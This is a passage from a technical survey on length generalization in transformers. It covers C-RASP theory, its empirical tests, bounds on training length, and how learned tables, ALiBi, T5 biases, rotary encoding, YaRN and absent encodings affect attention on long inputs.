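| Parity (an even number of a's among other symbols) | No program exists |
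| Whether the last symbol other than e is b | No program exists |
| Copying arbitrary strings | No suitable Limit Transformer exists |
| Adding numbers of any length | No suitable Limit Transformer exists |

Both tasks are to decide whether a string contains an even number of a's. If the string contains only a's, its length determines the answer, and periodic position vectors are enough. If b's can appear between the a's, position alone no longer determines how many a's there have been.

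For copying and addition, Huang, Yang and colleagues use an argument about communication. Alice holds the first half of an input of $2N$ tokens, and Bob holds the second. If a suitable Limit Transformer performs the task, Alice needs to send only $C\log N$ bits for Bob to compute everything the model does in the second half, where $C$ doesn't depend on $N$. This is enough because, beyond a short distance, attention depends only on the tokens and their place in a repeating pattern. The keys in the first half therefore fall into a fixed number of groups, and Alice can send one summary per group.

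An arbitrary string of $N$ binary symbols contains $N$ bits of information, and Bob needs all of them to copy it. If $C = 200$, Alice may send about 2,000 bits for a string of 1,000 symbols, which is enough, but only 2,400 bits for a string of 4,096 symbols, which is too few. A larger $C$ only raises the length at which copying fails. The argument doesn't apply to parity, where Alice could send a single bit, so the proof that no C-RASP program recognizes parity has to use a different method.

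### How well the theory predicted trained models

The theorem does not directly cover ordinary training, so Huang, Yang and colleagues tested whether they could use C-RASP to predict its results. They trained models on 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. They trained on inputs of at most 50 tokens and tested separately on inputs of 51 to 100 tokens and 101 to 150 tokens. They counted an output as correct only if the model was right at every step.

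C-RASP programs exist for 13 of the 17 languages and provably do not exist for the other four. Models generalized only on the 13. Results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the theory, including the difference between copying with and without repeats. C-RASP predicted generalization much better than standard measures of a task's complexity did.

These experiments tested the best of several models for each task. The researchers tried settings from simple to complex until one performed well at lengths below 100, so they used results beyond the training length to choose the model. Only the tests at lengths 101 to 150 measure generalization past the lengths used for training and selection. The prediction is weaker for a single training run. For example, periodic C-RASP programs can solve interleaved majorities, but none of the ten models that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained on three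 interleaved majorities generalized.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program, without searching for one. The procedure starts from an algebraic description of the language and repeatedly factors out a counter that ranges over all the integers. The language is in C-RASP if what remains becomes simple enough for a single counter, and is not if factoring stops changing the description before then. The procedure runs in time polynomial in the size of the algebraic description.

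The procedure can distinguish languages that look almost the same, such as the one made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order and the one made of the blocks "ab" and "aabb". Models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens generalized very differently on these two languages when tested on strings of up to 150. Over a broad set of regular languages, membership in C-RASP again predicted generalization better than existing classifications. This supports the theory, but it isn't an independent test because several researchers worked on both papers.

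### An outside test

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do. In their experiments on length generalization, they trained models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs of size up to 256. They used three model sizes, nine ways of encoding position and five random seeds per combination. They counted a task as solved if a single model stayed above 90% accuracy, adjusted for guessing, at every input size.

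C-RASP matched the outcome on 13 of 16 tasks, and the next best theory matched 10. Its three mismatches were:

| Task | C-RASP prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket, limited depth | Success | Failure |
| Two types of bracket, limited depth | Success | Failure |
| One induction step | Failure | Success in 5 of 27 configurations |

The failures with brackets may partly reflect a harder test, since Altabaa and colleagues extended the input to eight times the training length, while the earlier experiments in which models recognized nested brackets extended it to three times. For the induction step, the version of C-RASP matters. Altabaa and colleagues used a version that only counts over the whole prefix. Huang, Yang and colleagues show that adding local relations lets C-RASP express some induction tasks. Whether it could then express this induction step depends on details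 such as which earlier match the model has to use.

Some of the correct predictions are also weaker than the count suggests. For brackets of a single type with unlimited depth, only one of 27 configurations generalized, with one seed out of five, and it had no position encoding. The best result for each task could come from any of the nine encodings, so the test doesn't measure how well the theory works for position tables in particular.

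Parity is a case where a theory can make the right prediction for the wrong reason. In a separate experiment that kept inputs at the training size, Altabaa and colleagues trained models on 65,536 examples of size 8, and the models got only 50% to 59% of those same examples right. The theorem cannot explain this failure, because its idealized learner fits the training inputs by definition. The failure seems to come from optimization rather than extrapolation.

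The theory also transfers poorly to large language models. With reasoning mode switched off, the results of five pretrained models matched C-RASP on 12 of 17 tasks. None of the five models solved majority at 128 items, although small models trained only on that task generalized well. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenization and training data may contribute to such differences.

### How long the training inputs must be

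A guarantee that starts at an unknown length is of limited use. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, ask how far two Limit Transformers have to agree before they must agree, approximately, at every length. One of them represents the task and the other what the learner has found. For models with one layer, a sufficient length is of the order of whichever of these is larger:

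$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad \text{or} \qquad |\Sigma|^6\,\Delta^7\left(\frac{L\,\tau}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different tokens, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and $L$ measures the size of the weights. $\Delta$ and $\tau$ are the period and the range of local attention. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest nonzero gap between two scores that can compete for the same query.

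The first part of the bound comes from log-length scaling. Above $2^{p/\gamma}$ tokens, rounding sets every weight below the highest to zero, and the head averages its top-scoring keys. With $p = 8$ bits and a margin $\gamma$ of 1, this happens above 256 tokens. A margin of 0.5 raises the threshold to 65,536 tokens, and a margin of 0.25 raises it to over 4 billion.

The second part comes from replacing a long input with a short one that has the same effect. If a head averages over 600,000 a's and 400,000 b's, three a's and two b's produce the same average. The proof constructs a short string that approximately preserves these proportions for both models at once. If the models agree on the short string, they must nearly agree on the long one. Doubling the vocabulary size multiplies this part of the bound by 64, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128.

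Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound for two-layer transformers that grows with the size of the weights. They assume infinite precision for this bound because the second layer receives mixtures of tokens that vary almost continuously. All of these bounds give sufficient lengths, so a much shorter length may be enough for a real model.

No such formula is possible for general C-RASP programs, because the earlier result that no algorithm can compute a sufficient test length applies even to programs with only two levels of counting. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves this using equations between whole numbers. A program can check whether the counts of different letters in a string satisfy equations such as $x + y = z$ and $x \cdot y = z$, so that it accepts at least one string if and only if the equations have a solution. If a sufficient length could be computed from a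 program's size, testing every string up to that length would show whether any given system of such equations has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

This is a worst case over all programs of a given size, and it doesn't make every task intractable. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), whose work the same paper extends, had shown that strings up to a length quadratic in the largest constant are enough to identify majority among programs with one level of counting. Programs that add counts but never subtract them, which correspond to transformers with fixed precision throughout, also have a computable bound. It is exponential in program size, and some of these programs do require strings that long. But no program of this kind can express majority at unlimited lengths.

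### How many examples, and how long

Zetzsche and colleagues show that, for the programs that only add counts and those with one level of counting, a learner needs only strings with short compressed descriptions, such as "a thousand a's, then b". The number of examples is then exponential in program size, whereas using all exponentially long strings would normally require a doubly exponential number.

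This helps to explain an apparent counterexample to the theory. C-RASP can express parity with at most $k$ a's for any fixed $k$, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalize on it. In experiments they fail even at $k = 50$. The smallest known programs for this task grow polynomially with $k$, so under the new bound transformers may need exponentially many examples. A program that checks only whether there are more than $k$ a's needs to store one number of about $\log k$ bits. The bound for this kind of task is polynomial in $k$, and transformers generalized much better on it. The original theorem could still hold for bounded parity, with an $N_0$ far beyond any realistic training set.

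Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study how the number and length of training examples trade off. They prove that two transformers with fixed precision and no position encoding agree on every string if they agree on all strings up to some length $C$, which depends on the models' size, the vocabulary and the precision. The proof considers a machine that reads a string and tracks whether the two models have disagreed. The machine never returns to a state it has left, so it can pass through only a limited number of states, and $C$ is an upper limit on that number.

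Random strings may need to be longer than $C$ to take the machine through all these states. For $N$ random training strings of up to $K$ tokens, the error rate on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{A}{N\,a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K) = \Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \geq C\right]$$

where $s$ is the number of different tokens and $A$ depends mainly on model size and precision. The binomial probability is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ trials, when each trial succeeds with probability $1/s$. It is a lower limit on how often a training string takes the machine to a final state. With two symbols and $C = 10$, the requirements are:

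| Training length $K$ | $a_C(K)$ | Relative number of examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | No guarantee |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.7 |
| 40 | Nearly 1 | 1.0 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 tokens reduces the number of examples needed about 600-fold, but doubling it again helps little. Henry and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained in the ordinary way and tested at five times the training length. In one task, where the model had to report whether all 15 symbols of an alphabet had occurred, training on fewer, longer strings could produce much better generalization than training on many short ones with the same total number of tokens.

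Henry and colleagues kept only runs with perfect training accuracy, in line with their theory. They also caution that the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic numbers for models at full precision. Learned position tables are hard to include, partly because they add parameters as the input grows.

### Why expressible tasks can still be hard to learn

One of the idealized learners in this work draws random parameter settings until one fits the training data. It is therefore more likely to find a function that many settings produce. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculate what share of a bounded region of settings solves a task exactly at length $n$. They study one-layer models with log-length scaling:

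| Task | How the share changes with length |
|---|---|
| Report the first symbol | Stays roughly constant |
| Majority | Falls as $1/(n\log n)$ |
| Retrieve the item at a given index | Falls as $1/n^3$ |
| Parity | Zero |

The rate for majority fits the example of unequal votes. A string of odd length $n$ can have just one more a than b, so the score gap must be smaller than about $2/(n\log n)$ for the transformer to classify every string of that length correctly. From 50 to 150 tokens, the permitted gap shrinks to about a quarter of its value at 50. At the rate for indexing, the share of correct settings would shrink to 1/27 of its initial value over the same range.

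These calculations describe the set of possible solutions, not any one model, but they can guide improvements to the architecture. For indexing, Zhu and Chiang identified two errors that grow with length and studied a model designed to remove one of them. In theory, the share then falls only as $1/n$. When trained, this model reached 85% accuracy at ten times the training length, compared with 60% for the original.

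Another approach considers how many tokens affect the answer. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* studies an abstract version of an attention head and shows that it can generalize on tasks where only a small subset of the tokens matters. Consistent with this, some of the models tested by Altabaa and colleagues generalized when the answer depended on a few fixed positions, even if it was the parity of the bits at those positions. But models also generalize on majority, which depends on every token, so sparsity isn't necessary.

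Sensitivity distinguishes majority from parity better. A function's sensitivity is the number of symbols in the input that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over inputs. For binary strings of 100 symbols, it is 100 for parity and about 8 for majority. Hahn and Rofin (2024), whose theory is one of the seven that Altabaa and colleagues tested, show that parameter settings that compute a highly sensitive function well are isolated and hard to reach. Their theory is about what training is likely to find, whereas C-RASP describes what a perfect learner would eventually have to find.

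### What to verify in a trained model

To argue from the theorem to one trained model, an analyst would have to check that the model resembles the idealized learner's choice closely enough at the target length. The main conditions are:

| Condition in the theory | What to verify |
|---|---|
| The task has a suitable Limit Transformer | Find a C-RASP program, or use the decision procedure if the task is a regular language |
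| The model fits all short inputs | Derive this from the weights or a recovered program, since tests cover only a sample |
| Terms with two position vectors depend only on distance | Check the diagonals of the position scores and path products in every layer |
| Terms with one position vector are constant | Check that no token's preference changes along the table |
| Distant positions have no accidental attention | Calculate the scores at every distance up to the target length |
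| Scores grow with the logarithm of length | If they don't, check that each head's margin is large enough at the target length |
| There is no LayerNorm | Limit how much its divisors can change the result |

Trained models rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the analyst has to show that the deviations, such as irregular diagonals or a slight preference for one symbol, are too small to change any output at the target length. In a model with several layers, small errors in one layer can affect attention in the next, so checking each head separately isn't enough.

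A model that fails a condition may still generalize to longer inputs. GPT-2's position bias changes along the table, so a strict check of the terms with one position vector would reject it, but under a causal mask the bias acts as an ordinary distance penalty. The trained head that scores about 2 at even distances and −1.5 at odd ones also fails a condition, because it adds about 3.1 to the theoretical penalty for every additional position and that penalty grows without limit. The trained model still generalized. Since the guarantee covers periodic tasks, the idealized learner must represent this pattern differently, perhaps by passing position vectors through value matrices.

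The weights can also give more precise information than the theorem. If the majority model with a score gap of 0.01 uses ordinary attention instead of log-length scaling, each a counts about 0.99 times as much as a b at every length, and the model makes its first error at 201 tokens. Someone who read the gap from the weights could predict this length and which strings the model would get wrong, whereas knowing only that it was correct on all strings of up to 50 tokens would not be enough to tell whether it would ever fail.

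## Rotary, bias-based and absent position encodings

Most current language models have no learned position table, so there are no rows to inspect or extend. They encode position with a formula or a small set of learned numbers instead, and some layers get no position information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives only the older GPT-2 and BERT as examples of models with learned tables. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) calls rotary encoding (RoPE) the de facto standard and cites models as recent as DeepSeek-V4.

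Some models vary the encoding from layer to layer, as *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) describes in a comparison of 22 open-weight models. These models often combine local layers, which attend only to a window of recent tokens, with global layers, which attend to the whole input. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) report in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* that developers of such hybrids have moved from rotary to partial rotary encoding in the global layers, and most recently to no position encoding in those layers.

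| Encoding | Examples |
|---|---|
| Learned position table | GPT-2, BERT |
| Fixed distance penalty (ALiBi) | BLOOM, MPT |
| Rotary encoding | Llama, Qwen, Mistral |
| Rotary encoding with different settings in local and global layers | Gemma 3, Gemma 4 |
| No encoding in some layers | Command R7B, SmolLM3, Kimi K3 |

The alternatives to a table differ in how much of the attention score between two distant positions one can calculate in advance.

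### T5: one learned bias for all distant tokens

In T5 models, each attention score includes a learned bias for the range that the distance $d$ falls into. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, give the exact rule for a causal model. With T5's original settings of 32 biases and a cutoff of 128, the number of the bias is

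$$\mathrm{bucket}(d) = \begin{cases} d & d < 16 \\ 16 + \left\lfloor 16\,\dfrac{\ln(d/16)}{\ln 8} \right\rfloor & 16 \leq d < 128 \\ 31 & d \geq 128 \end{cases}$$

Because of the rounding, bias 31 already applies at distance 113 and beyond. A head's 32 biases therefore determine its positional preference at every length, and anyone can read them from the parameters.

They also determine how much attention distant tokens receive in total. Suppose the exponentials of the biases for the nearest 113 keys add up to 20, and bias 31, which all more distant keys share, is −4. If content is ignored, those distant keys together get 45% of the attention at 1,024 tokens and 88% at 8,192. Since a key 200 places back and one 20,000 places back have the same bias, only their content can make their attention weights differ.

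The shared bias is also reliable only to the extent that it was trained. If no training input has more than 40 tokens, biases 23 to 31 never receive a gradient, because bias 23 starts at distance 40. They are then untrained, like the unused rows of a position table.

### ALiBi: a fixed penalty per place

ALiBi subtracts $md$ from each score, where the slope $m$ is a constant that the designer chooses for each head. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. The positional weights form a geometric series, so on a long input the keys at distance $D$ or more hold a share of

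$$\frac{\sum_{d \geq D} e^{-md}}{\sum_{d \geq 0} e^{-md}} = e^{-mD}$$

The head's reach follows directly:

| Slope | Effective token count | Nearest keys that hold 99% of the positional kernel | Distance at which the penalty reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 1/16 | 32 | 74 | 160 |
| 1/256 | 512 | 1,179 | 2,560 |

The last column shows how much farther back a head can attend when a key's content score is high. With a slope of 1/16, a key whose content score is 10 higher than the current token's can receive as much attention as the current token from 160 places back, but not from 200. If a bound on the head's weights limits its content scores, it also limits how far back a token can be and still receive more attention than the current one.

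Even so, a model with ALiBi can fail on long inputs. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on inputs of 2,048 tokens with several encodings. On inputs of 8,192 tokens, the ALiBi version's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) did not stay stable. The penalty alone doesn't explain this, because with a slope of 1/256, keys more than 2,048 places back hold only 0.03% of the kernel. The cause may lie in the content scores or in effects that build up over many layers, neither of which can be inferred from the slopes.

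### Why rotary scores depend on distance

Rotary encoding divides the entries of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $i$, it rotates the point by the angle $i\theta$, where $\theta$ is fixed for that pair. Write $R(\phi)$ for a rotation by the angle $\phi$. For one pair of entries from the query and the key, the contribution to the score is

$$\big(R(i\theta)q\big)^\top R(j\theta)k = q^\top R(-i\theta)R(j\theta)\,k = q^\top R(-d\theta)\,k$$

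The two positions have disappeared, and only $d = i - j$ remains. Multiplying out gives

$$(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2)\cos(\theta d) + (q_1k_2 - q_2k_1)\sin(\theta d)$$

The full score is a sum of such waves, one for each pair, a form that *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) also uses. For given queries and keys, the diagonals are therefore constant apart from rounding, so translation invariance needs no testing. In later layers the queries and keys may carry position information, so a head's attention can still depend on absolute position.

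With rotary encoding, the attention score between two tokens is a sum of waves in the distance between them. The content of the tokens determines each wave's height and where it peaks, so there is no separate position score like $p_i^\top M p_j$. In the first layer, one can calculate the attention score from the parameters for any two tokens at any distance. In later layers, it also depends on what the earlier layers computed.

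Attention scores in trained models may be simpler than this formula allows. In *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, Han and Ji (2025) found that the scores correlated linearly at 0.959 with an approximation that adds a positional part to a content part. They attribute this to a pattern that models learn, not to the architecture, and use it to explain why language models can still understand text when token positions are perturbed. If the two parts add, moving a token changes the positional part of its score but not the content part.

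This would let an analyst estimate one positional curve per head, as they could for a model with a table. But a correlation of 0.959 leaves about 8% of the variance unexplained, and it doesn't guarantee that the two parts stay separate at distances longer than those in training.

### Angles that training never reached

The pairs rotate at very different speeds. For a head with 128 entries and the usual base of 10,000, pair $r$ (counting from 0) turns by $\theta_r = 10{,}000^{-r/64}$ radians per place. It completes a turn every $2\pi \cdot 10{,}000^{r/64}$ places:

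| Pair | Places per turn | Turns within 4,096 places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.00 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.08 |

With a training length of 4,096, pairs 46 to 63 never complete a full turn, so longer inputs rotate them to angles that did not occur in training. These are 18 of the 64 pairs, or 36 of the 128 entries. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) gives the same count for Llama 2.

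Pair 55, for example, makes a full turn in about 17,200 positions. Suppose a query and a key match on this pair, adding 6 to the score at distance 0. At distance 4,096, the pair has made almost a quarter turn, and the match adds only about 0.45. At 8,192, the pair has made almost half a turn, so the match subtracts 5.9. One can calculate this reversal from the parameters, but training could not have corrected it.

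The fast pairs go through every angle in training, but at a new distance the angles of all the pairs form a combination that the model hasn't processed before. The slow pairs can't replace the fast ones. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) notes that slowly rotating components stay predictable but change the score too little to separate adjacent positions. Moving one position rotates pair 63 by less than 0.007 degrees.

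The base affects how many pairs are undertrained. With a base of about 650, every pair would complete a full turn within 4,096 positions. Li reports a study in which fine-tuning with a smaller base could improve extrapolation, probably for this reason. A larger base can also help because it slows the rotation, so unfamiliar angles appear at later positions. Li cautions against treating the study's formula for the resulting length as a hard limit, since the evidence comes mainly from Llama 2.

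A designer can also stop some pairs from rotating by setting their speeds to zero. *AdaRoPE* points out that this gives partial rotary encoding, and that setting all the speeds to zero removes the encoding. If the designer stops the slowest pairs, a match on them contributes the same amount at any distance, so its effect can't reverse.

### How position interpolation and YaRN change the angles

Methods for extending the context of a rotary model slow the rotation of some or all pairs. Position interpolation divides every position, and therefore every angle, by the extension factor $s$. With $s = 2$, tokens 8,192 places apart get the angles that belonged to distance 4,096, so every angle is back within the range used in training. But tokens one place apart get the angles for half a place, so a head that attended one place back may attend two places back, as it would with an interpolated table.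 Li reports that position interpolation extended models from about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens after brief fine-tuning, with some loss of performance at the original lengths.

Newer methods try to leave the fast pairs alone. NTK-aware scaling raises the base so that pair $r$ slows by a factor of $s^{-r/63}$ in a 128-entry head. YaRN instead multiplies each speed by

$$\frac{1-\kappa}{s} + \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is 1 for the fastest pairs, 0 for the slowest, and in between for the rest. It also rescales the attention scores. For $s = 2$, the methods multiply the speeds by these factors:

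| Pair | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Between 0.50 and 1.00 |
| 63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A variant called dynamic NTK sets $s$ from the current input length, so short inputs keep their original angles. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, the rotary TinyLlama had a perplexity of 10.2 on books at its training length of 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. Dynamic NTK reduced perplexity at 4,096 tokens to 10.5, but it was still 28.6 at 8,192. With this method, the score between two tokens also depends on the input length, so any prediction has to specify that length.

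Low perplexity doesn't show that a model uses distant text. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) tested YaRN without fine-tuning on inputs up to twice the training length. YaRN kept perplexity steady, but so did cutting off the older text. In both cases, the model failed to retrieve facts from far back in the input.

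The formula for the angles suggests why. Heads that select tokens by position mainly use fast pairs, which YaRN hardly changes. Heads that match content mainly use slow pairs, which YaRN changes most at long distances. At distance 4,000, the match on pair 55 originally added 0.7 to the score. If YaRN halves the speed of this pair, the same match adds 4.5. YaRN changes the score of every key at that distance, relevant or not, so the attention between them shifts even at distances that training covered. Someone with the parameters can calculate the shift for any query and key, but predicting which of the model's answers will change is much harder.

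### Rotary heads as fixed-distance lookups

Jerad and colleagues studied how well a rotary head can select the key exactly $k$ places back. In their construction, a single pair gives the score

$$C\cos\big(g(i - k - j)\big)$$

where $C$ is the wave's height and $g$ its speed. The target $j = i - k$ gets the highest score, $C$. If $g$ is the usual top speed of 1 radian per place, the wave never repeats exactly, because no whole number of places makes a whole number of turns. In exact arithmetic, the target would therefore be the unique maximum at any length.

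But the wave comes very close to repeating:

| Places from the target | Shortfall, as a fraction of $C$ | $C$ needed for a gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 17 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 201 |
| 44 | 0.00016 | 51,000 |
| 710 | 0.0000000018 | 4.4 billion |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the cosine 710 places from the target rounds to exactly 1, so the two keys tie for any value of $C$. Jerad and colleagues prove that such a head works as a fixed-distance lookup only up to a length that depends on the wave's height and speed and on the numerical precision. Real heads can combine several pairs to break such ties, so their range may be longer.

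The evidence from training comes from small classifiers, not language models. Jerad and colleagues trained them on strings of at most 40 symbols and recorded the longest length up to which they made no errors. To recognize strings that end in "a", a model has to look one place back from the end marker. Rotary models did better on this than models without position encoding at six of seven bases, but with the standard base of 10,000 they averaged only 45.5 symbols. They did worse than models without encoding when the relevant symbols could be far away:

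| Strings to recognize | No encoding, average length | Rotary encoding, range of averages over seven bases |
|---|---|---|
| Start with "a" | 470.5 | 146.9–402.9 |
| Contain "ab" | 92.9 | 46.1–61.9 |

Behaviour at long distances would be easier to infer if the rotation angles repeated exactly. If a pair of dimensions returns to its starting angle every $m$ places, training on inputs longer than $m$ covers all of its angles. Jerad and colleagues built models with repeating angles to recognize strings of even length, and the best one was perfect on strings of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested. No model with standard rotary encoding generalized perfectly on this task at any base.

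### What a model can tell without any encoding

Even without a position encoding, a causal model can usually recover some position information from the mask. It can't if all the tokens are identical, because each head then averages identical values and returns the same vector at every position. The MLPs and normalization steps preserve this equality. Gelberg and colleagues conclude that the model's output is the same at every position, whatever the weights and sequence length.

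A start marker changes this because, under a causal mask, a head that attends equally to all available tokens gives the marker $1/t$ of its attention at position $t$. The bracket-recognizing program uses the same signal. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that an MLP can convert this signal into a position, and that later heads can then compare positions to obtain distances.

The difficulty is that neighbouring values move closer together. The signals at positions $t-2$ and $t-1$ differ by

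$$\frac{1}{t-2} - \frac{1}{t-1} = \frac{1}{(t-1)(t-2)}$$

This is 0.014 at $t = 10$, 0.0001 at $t = 100$ and 0.000001 at $t = 1{,}000$. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values start to round to the same number within the first 256 positions.

Training on 50 tokens covers signals from 1 down to 0.02. The signals for all later positions fall between 0.02 and 0. Because an MLP is a continuous function, its output must level off as the signal approaches 0, so distant positions become increasingly hard to distinguish using this signal.

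With a position table, the previous-token head that an induction head relies on can have the same margin at position 40 and position 900. Without position encodings, a head that compares the signals $1/j$ directly would have to multiply them by about 78,000 to separate keys $t-1$ and $t-2$ by 8 units at $t = 100$, and by about 8 million at $t = 1{,}000$. An MLP can stretch the signal first, but only with fixed weights.

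Jerad and colleagues show that a model with fixed precision and no position encoding can't decide at every length whether a string contains "ab", which requires looking one position back. In their experiments, such models remained perfectly accurate up to more than twice the training length on average, so the limit may not matter for inputs moderately longer than those in training.

Early experiments suggested that transformers generalize better to longer inputs without position encodings. In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, addition and sorting. On most tasks, the training examples had lengths up to 20 and the test examples up to 40. Models without encodings generalized best overall, closely followed by those with T5's biases. ALiBi came next, while rotary and sine-and-cosine encodings did poorly. The study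 excluded learned tables because they have no vectors for unseen positions. The models without encodings had attention patterns most similar to those of the T5-style models, so they had apparently learned to use relative distance.

### Removing the encoding after training

Gelberg and colleagues found that, in ordinary language modelling, models without position encoding had a higher loss than rotary models throughout training. Their explanation is that token embeddings are almost identical at the start of training, so attention is almost uniform. Without position encoding, the gradients that would make a head attend more to certain positions are then very small, whereas rotary encoding makes positions distinguishable from the first step.

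Gelberg and colleagues therefore train with rotary encoding and remove it near the end. In one comparison, they trained a rotary model for 14,000 steps, removed the encoding and trained for another 2,000 steps at the original length. This model matched the loss of one that kept rotary encoding for all 16,000 steps, and had lower perplexity than one that never had it. It could also retrieve facts from inputs twice as long as any it was trained on. They report similar results for models with up to 7 billion parameters.

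Removing the encoding eliminates the untrained angles but doesn't stop attention from spreading over more keys. Predictions for the original model also don't carry over to the retrained one, just as they don't when LayerNorm is removed by fine-tuning.

### Position vectors in the activations

Dong and colleagues averaged each of their TinyLlama models' activations at each position over 32,000 text samples, much as Song and Zhong had done for GPT-2. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct average vectors. By the seventh layer, every position did, in models with and without position encoding.

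The first few tokens seem to act as anchors for the rest. Dong and colleagues removed the position-dependent part of these vectors from the attention values of chosen tokens. In the model without position encoding, perplexity rose from 7.6 to over 1,000 when they removed it from the first four tokens, but only to 10.2 when they removed it from the next 250 or so. The rotary model and Llama-3-8B also broke down when it was removed from the first few tokens.

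Beyond the training length, the average vectors move away from those within it. When Llama-3-8B was run at twice its context window of 8,192 tokens, its perplexity rose from 6.7 to over 1,000, and the attention on its initial tokens fell from 0.47 within the window to 0.005 toward the end of the input. These results reflect both the shift in the average vectors and rotary angles that the model was not trained on.

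To find out whether the vectors themselves cause the failure, Dong and colleagues replaced them in the TinyLlama model without encoding. They took the average vectors from the first 2,048 positions, interpolated between them to cover longer inputs, and substituted the results after the fourth layer. The first four positions kept their original vectors. Perplexity on books changed as follows:

| Method | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
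|---|---|---|
| No change | 11.9 | Over 1,000 |
| Multiplying the attention scores by 1.2 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Replacing the vectors | 13.5 | 15.6 |

The replacement repairs most of the damage without changing any weights, which is good evidence that unfamiliar position vectors cause much of the failure. The repair was weaker at 8,192 tokens, where perplexity was 73.8 even with settings meant for that length. Dong and colleagues tested the replacement only on their own small models without position encodings. The vectors also come from running the model on text, so this approach infers behaviour on long inputs from measurements on short ones, not from the parameters alone.

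### Local windows

Limiting how far each layer can attend gives the most complete guarantee. If every layer attends to at most the last $W$ tokens, the output of a model with $L$ layers can depend on only about the last $WL$ tokens. Without position encoding, the output depends on nothing else, so the model processes longer inputs by repeating the same calculation on a moving window of that length.

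This agrees with the results of Dong and colleagues. TinyLlama has 22 layers, so with a window of 80 tokens, information can travel at most about 1,760 positions, less than the training length of 2,048. With this window, the version without position encoding kept a stable perplexity up to 8,192 tokens. With a window of 512, information can travel over 11,000 positions, and the version without position encoding failed beyond 2,048 tokens. The rotary version with the same window succeeded, perhaps because none of its heads compares tokens at an untrained distance.

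Hybrid models lose this guarantee because their global layers attend to the whole input. But the local layers can give the global ones a sense of distance that doesn't fade with length. Suppose a local layer averages unrelated values over the last $w$ tokens. Two of its outputs $d$ places apart share $w - d$ of their $w$ terms, so Dawes and colleagues estimate their cosine similarity as

$$1 - \frac{d}{w} \quad \text{for } d < w$$

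and zero beyond that. With a window of 128, outputs 10 places apart have a similarity of 0.92 at any position in the input. If the layer averaged over all earlier tokens instead, the similarity would be about 0.95 at position 100 and 0.995 at position 1,000, so nearby tokens would become harder to tell apart.

A global head can use these similarities to prefer recent tokens without a position encoding of its own. Dawes and colleagues found this preference in hybrid models with up to 350 million parameters. It grew stronger during training, and smaller windows produced a stronger preference and a lower loss. But in this simple calculation, all tokens beyond the window are equally dissimilar, so a global head would have to choose among them by content, much as a T5 head does beyond its cutoff.

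*Shifting Mechanisms* reports a related effect in models trained for comparison. Using local windows didn't change how the models retrieved information when all layers had rotary encoding, but removing the encoding from the global layers made the models rely more on meaning and reduced the quality of their position information. To predict what such a hybrid will retrieve from a long input, an analyst therefore needs to know more about the input's content than about its positions.

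## Checking a prediction against longer inputs

Whatever encoding a model uses, the only way to check a prediction about longer inputs is to run the model on some of them. The prediction has to come first, because an analyst who has watched a model fail at 700 tokens can usually find something in the weights that seems to explain it. The programs that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues recovered don't provide a clean test either, because the fitting already used long inputs.

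### Writing the prediction down first

Before first running the model on longer inputs, the analyst should write down which keys each important head will attend to, what the model will output, and at what length it will start to fail. Each prediction must be specific enough that the run could show it to be wrong.

Suppose a model has a table of 4,096 trained rows, and one of its heads gives its target a score 8 higher than every other key. As the input grows, the additional keys dilute the target's attention, which should fall to one half at about 3,000 tokens and to 0.42 at 4,096. If the model answers correctly whenever the target outweighs all the other keys together, errors should start near 3,000 tokens. A first error at 2,700 tokens would support the analysis, but one at 800 would mean that something else had gone wrong, even though the analysis correctly predicted that the model would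 fail.

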